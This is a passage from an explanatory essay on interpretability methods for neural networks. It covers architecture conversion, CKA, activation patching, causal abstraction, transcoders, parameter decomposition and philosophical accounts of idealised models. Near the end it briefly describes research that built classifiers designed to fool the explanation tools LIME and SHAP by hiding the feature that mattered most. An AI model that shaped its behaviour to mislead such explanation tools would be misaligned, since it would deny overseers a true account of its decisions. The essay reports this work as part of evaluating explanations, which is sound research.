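The previous examples compare networks with the same or similar designs. Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025), in *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, go much further and convert one architecture into another. The name comes from Plutarch's puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after people have replaced all its planks. The method has four steps:

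1. Freeze the original network, which they call the guide.
2. Replace its first component with one from the new architecture, and train the replacement until its outputs resemble the guide's at that point.
3. Replace the next component and train it together with the earlier replacements. Repeat this until no original component is left.
4. Train the whole new network on the task for 100 epochs.

In steps 2 and 3, the main measure of resemblance is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a batch of inputs, it builds one table of how similar each pair of inputs is according to the guide's activity, and another according to the new network's. If $K$ and $L$ are these tables after centring, so that each row and column averages zero, then

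$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\text{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(K^2)\,\text{tr}(L^2)}}$$

where $\text{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is 1 if the tables are the same apart from their overall scale. It doesn't depend on the order or number of neurons, which makes it possible to compare different architectures.

However, a high score can be misleading. Layers of a small GPT-2 with random weights scored 0.98 against layers of a trained GPT-2 Large, because each input's similarity to itself dominated both tables. Subramaniam and colleagues left out these self-similarity entries when converting the large model into the small one.

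The next table shows their main results. The image networks are scored by accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the language models by perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better). The last column shows the new architecture trained for the same number of steps without a guide.

| Conversion | Guide | Converted, trained guide | Converted, untrained guide | No guide |
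|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to MLP | 69.7% | 62.1% | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| DINOv2 to Patch-MLP | 81.0% | 72.6% | 70.4% | 68.7% |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 73.8% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| GPT-2 to recurrent network | 37.5 | 50.6 | 58.3 | 119.4 |
| GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 Small | 22.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 | 28.0 |

Some of these changes are drastic. ResNet-18 applies the same small pattern detectors all over an image, while the MLP isn't built to do this. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and uses attention to pass information between them, but the Patch-MLP processes each patch separately in the layers that replace attention. The converted GPT-2 has no attention heads to retrieve information from earlier words, so it must carry that information forward in a running state.

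The conversions also depended on the training procedure. When the researchers froze each replacement before adding the next, the MLP reached only 30.7%, because errors in early layers carried over into later ones.

### What the conversions say about the original

The ablations on the sentences about Mary and John show that GPT-2 uses attention, and that would be true even if the recurrent version had fully matched it. If readjustment can bring such different architectures close to the original, a match alone is weak evidence about which components the original used.

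An untrained ResNet-18, used as a guide, classifies only 0.1% of images correctly, the same as guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Yet the MLP converted from it was only about one percentage point less accurate than the MLP converted from a trained ResNet-18. The untrained guide had no learned method to pass on, so the MLP must have learned to classify images in the final stage of training. A good score after conversion is therefore not evidence that the new network inherited what its guide had learned.

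The guide's training helped more in some other cases. When GPT-2 was converted into a recurrent network, the trained guide gave a perplexity of 50.6 and the untrained one 58.3. With a second measure of resemblance, the perplexities were closer, at 47.4 and 49.7. On that measure, an untrained DINOv2 was no better than having no guide.

A different architecture doesn't prove that the mechanism is different, either. Suppose a pattern detector subtracts each pixel from the one before it. Given three pixels, it computes $x_1-x_2$ and $x_2-x_3$. An ordinary layer can do exactly the same with the weights

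$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\0&1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The MLP converted from ResNet-18 might therefore have kept some of the original's computations, although its design doesn't require it to. The Patch-MLP must differ more from its guide, because DINOv2 passes information between patches and the Patch-MLP can't. Subramaniam and colleagues suggest that the Patch-MLP still does well because DINOv2's attention mostly stays within a patch or its near neighbours when the model classifies images. They expect this limitation to matter more in tasks such as labelling every part of an image.

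These experiments don't show that any architecture can fully match any other. The MLP is 7.5 percentage points less accurate than ResNet-18, and the Patch-MLP is 8.5 points less accurate than DINOv2. The recurrent network's loss, calculated from its perplexity, is about 0.30 higher than GPT-2's. That difference is more than four times the residual effect of removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small on web text. Subramaniam and colleagues compare only overall scores, so we don't know how often the old and new networks gave the same answers. They also didn't give the guides the same extra training, so we can't calculate a residual effect.

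### Narrowing down the possible mechanisms

One reply is that most idealised variants change far less than these conversions do. Converting ResNet-18 into an MLP took 1,105 epochs of matching over 20 stages, before the final 100 epochs of training on the task. This reply holds when only a bias changes, but it weakens as more parameters can change, as with the substitutes that training can build after an ablation.

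The best support for fine-tuning is Turner and colleagues' finding that a network's starting weights largely determine which solution it reaches. A variant that starts from the target's trained weights may therefore tend to keep the target's solution. However, Turner and colleagues trained networks from random weights, so they didn't test this directly.

They also found that changing the architecture affected which solutions were common. When they repeated the timing task with gated recurrent units, a type of recurrent network that controls how much of its state to update at each step, the most common solution was one that never appeared in the 400 ordinary networks, although some solutions appeared in both. Replacing a component may therefore lead a variant to a method that the target would be unlikely to use.

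Harder tasks should also reduce the number of possible mechanisms, and Huang and colleagues provide good evidence of this for small recurrent networks. They found the same effect on dynamics and weights when they trained networks to predict a chaotic system and when they used gated recurrent units on one of the original tasks. But in each comparison, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. We don't yet know whether harder tasks also make networks with different architectures more alike, which is what matters for an idealised variant.

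Testing on a wider range of inputs can rule out some mechanisms. Longer intervals distinguished networks that had learned the same timing task, and rare text revealed that GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm could fail badly. More inputs would also distinguish $|x|$ from $x^2$, but they can't rule out every alternative. One program might add the numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time, while another calculates $n(n+1)/2$. Both give the same answer for every $n$, so their outputs can't show which method a program uses.

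Language modelling should limit degeneracy because it is difficult, covers varied inputs and requires a prediction at every position. If Turner and colleagues are right about tasks that need a constant output, language models should have fewer ways to succeed than networks that only have to produce a pulse at the end. The incomplete conversion of GPT-2 into a recurrent network fits this idea, but poor training or the new architecture's limited capacity could equally explain it.

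## How can one check that a variant explains the original network?

Researchers can check whether a variant explains the original network by changing the internal states of both and seeing whether they respond in the same way. This can distinguish two methods even when their outputs are the same. For example, two programs that add up the numbers from 1 to $n$ both give 10 for $n=4$. One adds the numbers one at a time and keeps a running total, so adding 10 to that total partway through changes the answer to 20. The other calculates $n(n+1)$ and halves it, so adding 10 before the halving changes the answer to 15.

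### Copying states between runs

The most common test of this kind is activation patching, which attribution patching approximates. It copies a state from a clean run, where the network gives the right answer, into a corrupted run on a similar prompt, where it doesn't.

If $g$ is a score for the behaviour, the recovery is

$$\frac{g_{\text{patched}}-g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}}-g_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

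For example, in the sentences about Mary and John, $g$ might be the correct name's score minus the other name's score. If $g$ is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, the recovery is 3/4.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, measured recovery on this task in GPT-2 Small. Restoring three heads that write the correct name recovered 96.4% of the clean behaviour on average, and restoring a circuit of thirteen heads recovered 97.2%. Patching tests whether the heads' outputs are sufficient to restore the answer, not whether they are necessary, so these results are consistent with Gong and colleagues' finding that the network can largely manage without three such heads.

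An interchange intervention also copies a state from one run into another, but neither prompt has to be a corrupted version of the other. The researcher predicts what the network should output after the copy, then checks the prediction.

Suppose the original network adds three numbers by computing $a+b$ and then adding $c$. A variant computes $b+c$ and then adds $a$. Their outputs always match, so a researcher might suppose that their intermediate values play the same role. To test this, we run both networks on (10, 20, 30), save the intermediate values, and copy them into runs on (1, 2, 3):

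| | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Normal output for (1, 2, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| Normal output for (10, 20, 30) | 60 | 60 |
| Intermediate value copied from the second run | 30 | 50 |
| Output for (1, 2, 3) with the copied value | 33 | 51 |

The last row shows that the supposition was wrong.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns this test into a definition. A simpler model explains a network, in this sense, if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. The researcher has to state in advance which parts correspond. One rule translates the network's internal states into those of the simpler model, and another, $\omega$, translates each intervention $i$ on the simpler model into an intervention on the network. Most experiments compare only the outputs. If $T$ is the original network and $V$ the simpler model, the fidelity is

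$$F=1-\mathbb{E}_{x,i}\Big[d\big(T(x,\omega(i)),\,V(x,i)\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is an input and $d$ is 0 if the two outputs agree and 1 if they don't. A fidelity of 1 means that they agreed after every intervention.

The simpler model can be a diagram, a short program or an idealised variant. A variant has an advantage because most of its parts have an obvious counterpart in the original. To test a GPT-2 variant without LayerNorm, one could run both networks on the same two texts. In each network, one would copy the same attention head's output from the first text's run into the second's, then compare how the predictions change. The copying takes place within each network, so it doesn't matter that the two networks' internal vectors have different magnitudes. If fine-tuning has changed what the head does, the predictions should change differently in the two networks.

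### Does a pruned circuit pass on the same information?

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, used a test of this kind on a small four-layer transformer. In each problem, the transformer was given a starting point and a list of facts of the form "A is B", and had to choose which of two candidates could be reached from the starting point by a chain of these facts. The training problems had chains of three to six facts, and the harder test problems had chains of seven to twelve.

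Researchers trained five versions of the model. Most did well on chains of familiar length, but not all of them solved the problems by following the chain. In the training data, the correct candidate tended to have fewer facts pointing to it than the wrong one. When the researchers reversed this without changing the answer, the accuracy of two versions changed a great deal, so those versions had been relying on a shortcut. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers should make more use of behavioural evidence like this, because unusual cases and patterns of failure can point to particular mechanisms.

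The version that did best on long chains uses latent reasoning. It feeds its final internal vector back in as the next input instead of writing out intermediate steps as text. It produces six such vectors, then answers from them alone. To find out what the vectors carry, Cheng and Zhang made pairs of problems that differ only in where two facts lead at a chosen depth in the chain, which reverses the correct answer. They ran both problems, copied one vector from the second run into the first, let the model compute the remaining vectors, and checked whether it now gave the second problem's answer.

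If the model searches forward along the chain, copying a vector should have an effect only after the search has reached the altered facts, because until then the search has found the same things in both runs. As expected, changes near the start of the chain took effect at early steps, and deeper changes took effect only at later steps. The steps don't correspond exactly to single facts, since six vectors can handle a chain of twelve.

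Next, the researchers simplified the part of the model that updates the vectors, which has 20 components (16 attention heads and 4 MLPs). One at a time, they replaced components with their average outputs, as long as the model still chose the same candidate at least 90% of the time and the gap between the two candidates' scores stayed close to the original. Eight components remained. On new problems with long chains, this pruned circuit made the same choice as the full model 90.9% of the time. Keeping eight random components instead gave 55.8%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two candidates.

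They then repeated the copying test on the pruned circuit, using separate problems with chains of eight facts in which the fourth was altered. Copying a vector increased the share of answers that switched by up to 69.9% in the full model and 63.9% in the pruned circuit, and the effect rose and fell similarly over the steps in both. Random sets of eight components showed little of this effect. The pruned circuit therefore reproduces both most of the model's answers and the way it passes on information.

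This is stronger evidence than a match in output, but it has limits. The figures compare how often the answer switched, so they don't show that the same problems switched in both networks. The researchers pruned only the updates between vectors, and all 20 components still took part in reading the problem and giving the answer. They also didn't retrain anything, so the circuit is an ablated copy of the model, not a readjusted variant. The copying test matters even more for a readjusted variant, because its remaining parts may have changed.

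Cheng and Zhang used the pruned circuit to work out what individual components do. One head in the last layer seems to look up facts that begin with an item the search has already reached and retrieve the items they lead to. The heads in that layer also compare the search with the candidates. The correct candidate's lead shrank when Cheng and Zhang replaced the search signal with one from a different starting point, and also when they swapped the information about where the candidates lie. Making both changes together restored the lead, as we would expect if the heads check whether the two match. But they ran these experiments in the pruned circuit, and the heads could have additional roles in the full model.

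### Which interventions, and how many?

A fidelity score depends on which interventions the researcher tries. If we had copied from a run on (4, 5, 6) in the adding example, both networks would have output 12, and we would have missed the difference between them.

Asiaee shows how large this effect can be in a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its second middle layer has 512 units, and several methods reduced these to 256. Each test copied the values of some of those 256 units from a second image, in both the original and the reduced network. The table shows how often the two networks then chose the same digit:

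| Method of reduction | About 10% of units copied | About 50% of units copied |
|---|---|---|
| Merge units, using learned linear formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Keep units at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

The same reduced network can score almost perfectly or quite poorly, depending on how many units the test copies. One likely reason is that the original still has the other 256 units, which hold values from the first image. When the test copies only a few units, the other 256 make little difference, because both networks still mostly process the first image. When it copies half, they can decide the answer. The reduced network's units were selected at random, so a score of 95% under mild interventions doesn't show that anyone chose the right units.

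The number of tests matters too. If a researcher fixes the number $n$ in advance and samples at random, the true fidelity lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. With 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so a measured fidelity of 95% could mean anything from 90.7% to 99.3%. A margin of one point would take about 18,400 tests.

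This formula fails if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, margins that stay valid however often someone checks. The simplest kind needed 1,141 tests to confirm that the network with the most variable units had a fidelity of at least 90% under mild interventions. A kind that accounts for how much the results vary needed 64. Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, if they weight the results to correct for this.

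However, running more tests makes us more certain only about the score. Asiaee points out that more tests can't show whether the measure captures the mechanism we want to understand.

### Other ways to divide up a network

Removing a head or a layer is most informative when that component performs a function on its own. But an MLP may perform many functions, and a function may be spread across several heads. Two other techniques divide the network into different units.

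A transcoder approximates an MLP with a large set of simple features, only a few of which are active for any one token. Each active feature adds a fixed pattern to the output, scaled by how strongly the feature is active. Researchers train the transcoder to reproduce the MLP's output, then put it in the MLP's place to make a replacement model. Like an idealised variant, this model is a copy of the network with one part replaced by something easier to understand, although a transcoder may have many more units than the MLP.

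With a replacement model, researchers can trace which features contributed to a particular prediction. Deleting the whole MLP can't reveal this, because it removes all the MLP's functions at once. The main risk is that the transcoder computes the same output in a different way from the MLP. Its features aren't the network's own weights, so it is hard to say which parts of the original network they correspond to. Larger transcoders also tend to split one broad feature into several narrow ones. In the extreme case, a transcoder could have a separate feature for every training example and match the MLP on those examples without explaining anything.

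Parameter decomposition instead divides up the network's own weights. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta$$

Each piece measures how strongly its input points in the direction $v_c$ and writes a multiple of $u_c$ to its output. $\Delta$ is a small remainder. A helper network estimates which pieces matter for each token. Training then requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the other pieces is weakened or removed, including combinations found by a search to change the output as much as possible.

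The combinations matter because the effects of different pieces can cancel out. For example, one piece might add 5 to a score while another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once would miss their effects. Removing either one alone changes the score by 5, so the network's output depends on both.

Braun and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. The model used about 10,000 pieces overall and about 205 for an average token. Most pieces of the query and key matrices had weight in every head of their layer. Removing one head at a time could easily miss a function spread across heads like this. The researchers call the spread of weights only weak evidence that heads work together, so they also studied particular behaviours, such as attending to the previous token, and found that these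 involved several heads.

This technique can be unfaithful too. The original model's loss was 2.71. With only the pieces that the helper network marked as important, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold, a level the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. The search for damaging combinations also succeeded when it ran for longer. After 20 steps, the average KL from the original's predictions was 0.83, far above the 0.05 that Garcia treats as negligible, and after 160 steps it was 25. So the pieces marked as unimportant can still matter a great deal in some combinations, though Braun and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't withstand every such attack.

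Parameter decomposition was also compared with transcoders. For the same number of active units, it usually gave a lower loss when each method had its standard training, but this advantage disappeared when both had the same training goals. Giving parameter decomposition eight times as many pieces hardly changed how many it used, whereas larger transcoders kept splitting features. These results come from the method's developers and from a single small language model, though the developers report seeing no splitting in other models either.

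Williams and colleagues question whether there is one correct way to divide up a network. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals, and none of these is the only real level. Similarly, heads may be the most useful units for making a model smaller, while pieces of weight matrices may be more useful for editing it. Braun and colleagues used such pieces to change how a model predicts emoticons. Whichever units researchers choose, some explanations are still better than others, and researchers can test them by intervening on those units in the original network and checking whether the results agree with the explanation.

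### When does a known distortion still explain?

Even a good variant differs from the original, so we need a way to decide which differences are acceptable. Sullivan compares two scientific models with false assumptions. The ideal gas law ignores the forces between molecules, but at low pressure and high temperature these hardly affect how a gas behaves. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads travels only 5 kilometres, while it tracked nitrogen from farms much further. This saved computing time but overstated the farms' share of the pollution, and the institute responsible for the model later dropped the assumption.

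Sullivan's SIDEs framework (the name stands for separating idealisation from deceptive "explanations") has five parts. Sullivan designed it for tools that explain a model's decisions, but it also fits idealised variants. The last column applies it to GPT-2 without LayerNorm:

| Part | Question | GPT-2 without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the simplification for? | To learn what LayerNorm does, or to make other components easier to study |
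| Practice | How do researchers simplify, and what justifies this? | They fix the scale and fine-tune, on the assumption that changes in scale matter little |
| Ideals | What should a good simplification preserve? | Whatever makes a difference to GPT-2's predictions |
| Rules | Which test would show that it does? | Agreement on a range of texts, and after matching interventions |
| Presentation | Will readers know what is distorted? | Only if they learn that fine-tuning changed other parameters as well |

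Whether a variant counts as explaining the original network can depend on the rule used to check it. Sullivan considers a rule called map, which requires the simpler model to give the same output as the original for every input. Another, called elimination, requires the original to give the same output after we remove any of the features that the simpler model treats as irrelevant. Either rule can be weakened to allow some exceptions.

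GPT-2 without LayerNorm comes close to satisfying map on ordinary web text, but it fails elimination. The variant implies that changes in the scale don't matter, yet the original GPT-2 breaks down when only the scale is fixed in every layer. The pruned reasoning circuit does better on elimination, because the trained model itself kept 90.9% of its choices after Cheng and Zhang removed twelve components. However, the strict rule requires testing every combination of the twelve, which they didn't do. Parameter decomposition has the same requirement for its unimportant pieces.

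Elimination is closely related to ablation, so self-repair can make a relevant feature look irrelevant. Sullivan suggests that an explanation may need to satisfy both rules, since a model can satisfy one without satisfying the other.

### Can a false model give real understanding?

Some critics reject any explanation that relies on a second, simpler model. They usually criticise LIME, a tool that fits a linear equation to a complex model's behaviour near a single case. LIME might report that a loan applicant's debts were the main reason for a refusal. In 2021, Babic and colleagues called such explanations "fool's gold" because they may have nothing to do with the real reasons for a decision, and leave people with "ersatz understanding".

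*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) answers the objection that a simpler model can't help us understand the original because it computes something different and its predictions don't always agree. Fleisher accepts both points but denies that they prevent understanding, because they are equally true of successful scientific models. One such model explains why vampire bats share food with bats that have failed to feed. It treats the bats as an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions are plainly false, but they make it easier to see how sharing is beneficial in the long run.

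According to Fleisher, a distortion can help in three ways. It can make a model simple enough to understand. It can mark a factor as unimportant by giving it an obviously false value, as when the ideal gas law sets the forces between molecules to zero. Or it can remove a factor that does matter to make another pattern easier to see, as in the bat model.

The last two are easy to confuse. Fixing the scale in GPT-2 makes each component's direct effect on the output easy to calculate, which is useful even if the scale matters, but it doesn't show that the scale is unimportant. The variant might therefore be a good idealisation for studying direct effects but a poor one for studying how GPT-2 copes with unusual text.

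Fleisher also considers the worry that a simple model may be a just-so story, plausible but untested. Fleisher replies that scientists can often understand complex systems only through models, which they judge by how well they fit the evidence and predict new results. Researchers who study neural networks can usually test a model further, because they can change almost any internal state of the original network and run it again, whereas biologists cannot rerun the evolution of bats. It is therefore reasonable to hold an idealised variant to a higher standard, and to give it less credit if nobody has checked whether it responds to interventions as the original does.

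### Possible and actual mechanisms

Philosophers distinguish explanations of how something could happen from explanations of how it does happen. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, apply this distinction to scientists who train a network to predict a natural phenomenon, work out how the network does it, and conclude that nature works the same way. Accurate predictions show that the network's outputs match what happens in nature, and a faithful explanation shows what the network computes. Even if both are perfect, neither shows that nature works the way the network does. The scientists have only a hypothesis about nature, which needs support from other evidence, such as established theory or experiments on the phenomenon.

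An argument similar to Oh and Jin's applies to idealised variants, which they don't discuss, with the original network in place of nature and the variant in place of the scientists' network. Different mechanisms can give the same outputs, so even a variant that matches the original perfectly and is completely understood shows only how the original could work. AutoHebb's idealised network, for example, shows how a network could learn a ranking, but not whether the full-size networks do it that way. Interchange interventions on the original can help settle such questions, and they are far easier to run than most experiments on nature.

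People may still find a simple model so convincing that they never run those experiments. Sullivan describes work by Slack and colleagues, who set out to fool LIME and a similar tool, SHAP, by building classifiers for which the tools gave explanations that hid the most important feature. The explanations looked reasonable, so a user would have had no reason to suspect them. A readjusted variant can mislead people even when nobody intends it to.

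A fine-tuned variant is more likely to mislead than the ideal gas law. People who use the gas law generally know what it leaves out, while people reading about a fine-tuned variant know about the deliberate change but not about everything else that fine-tuning altered.
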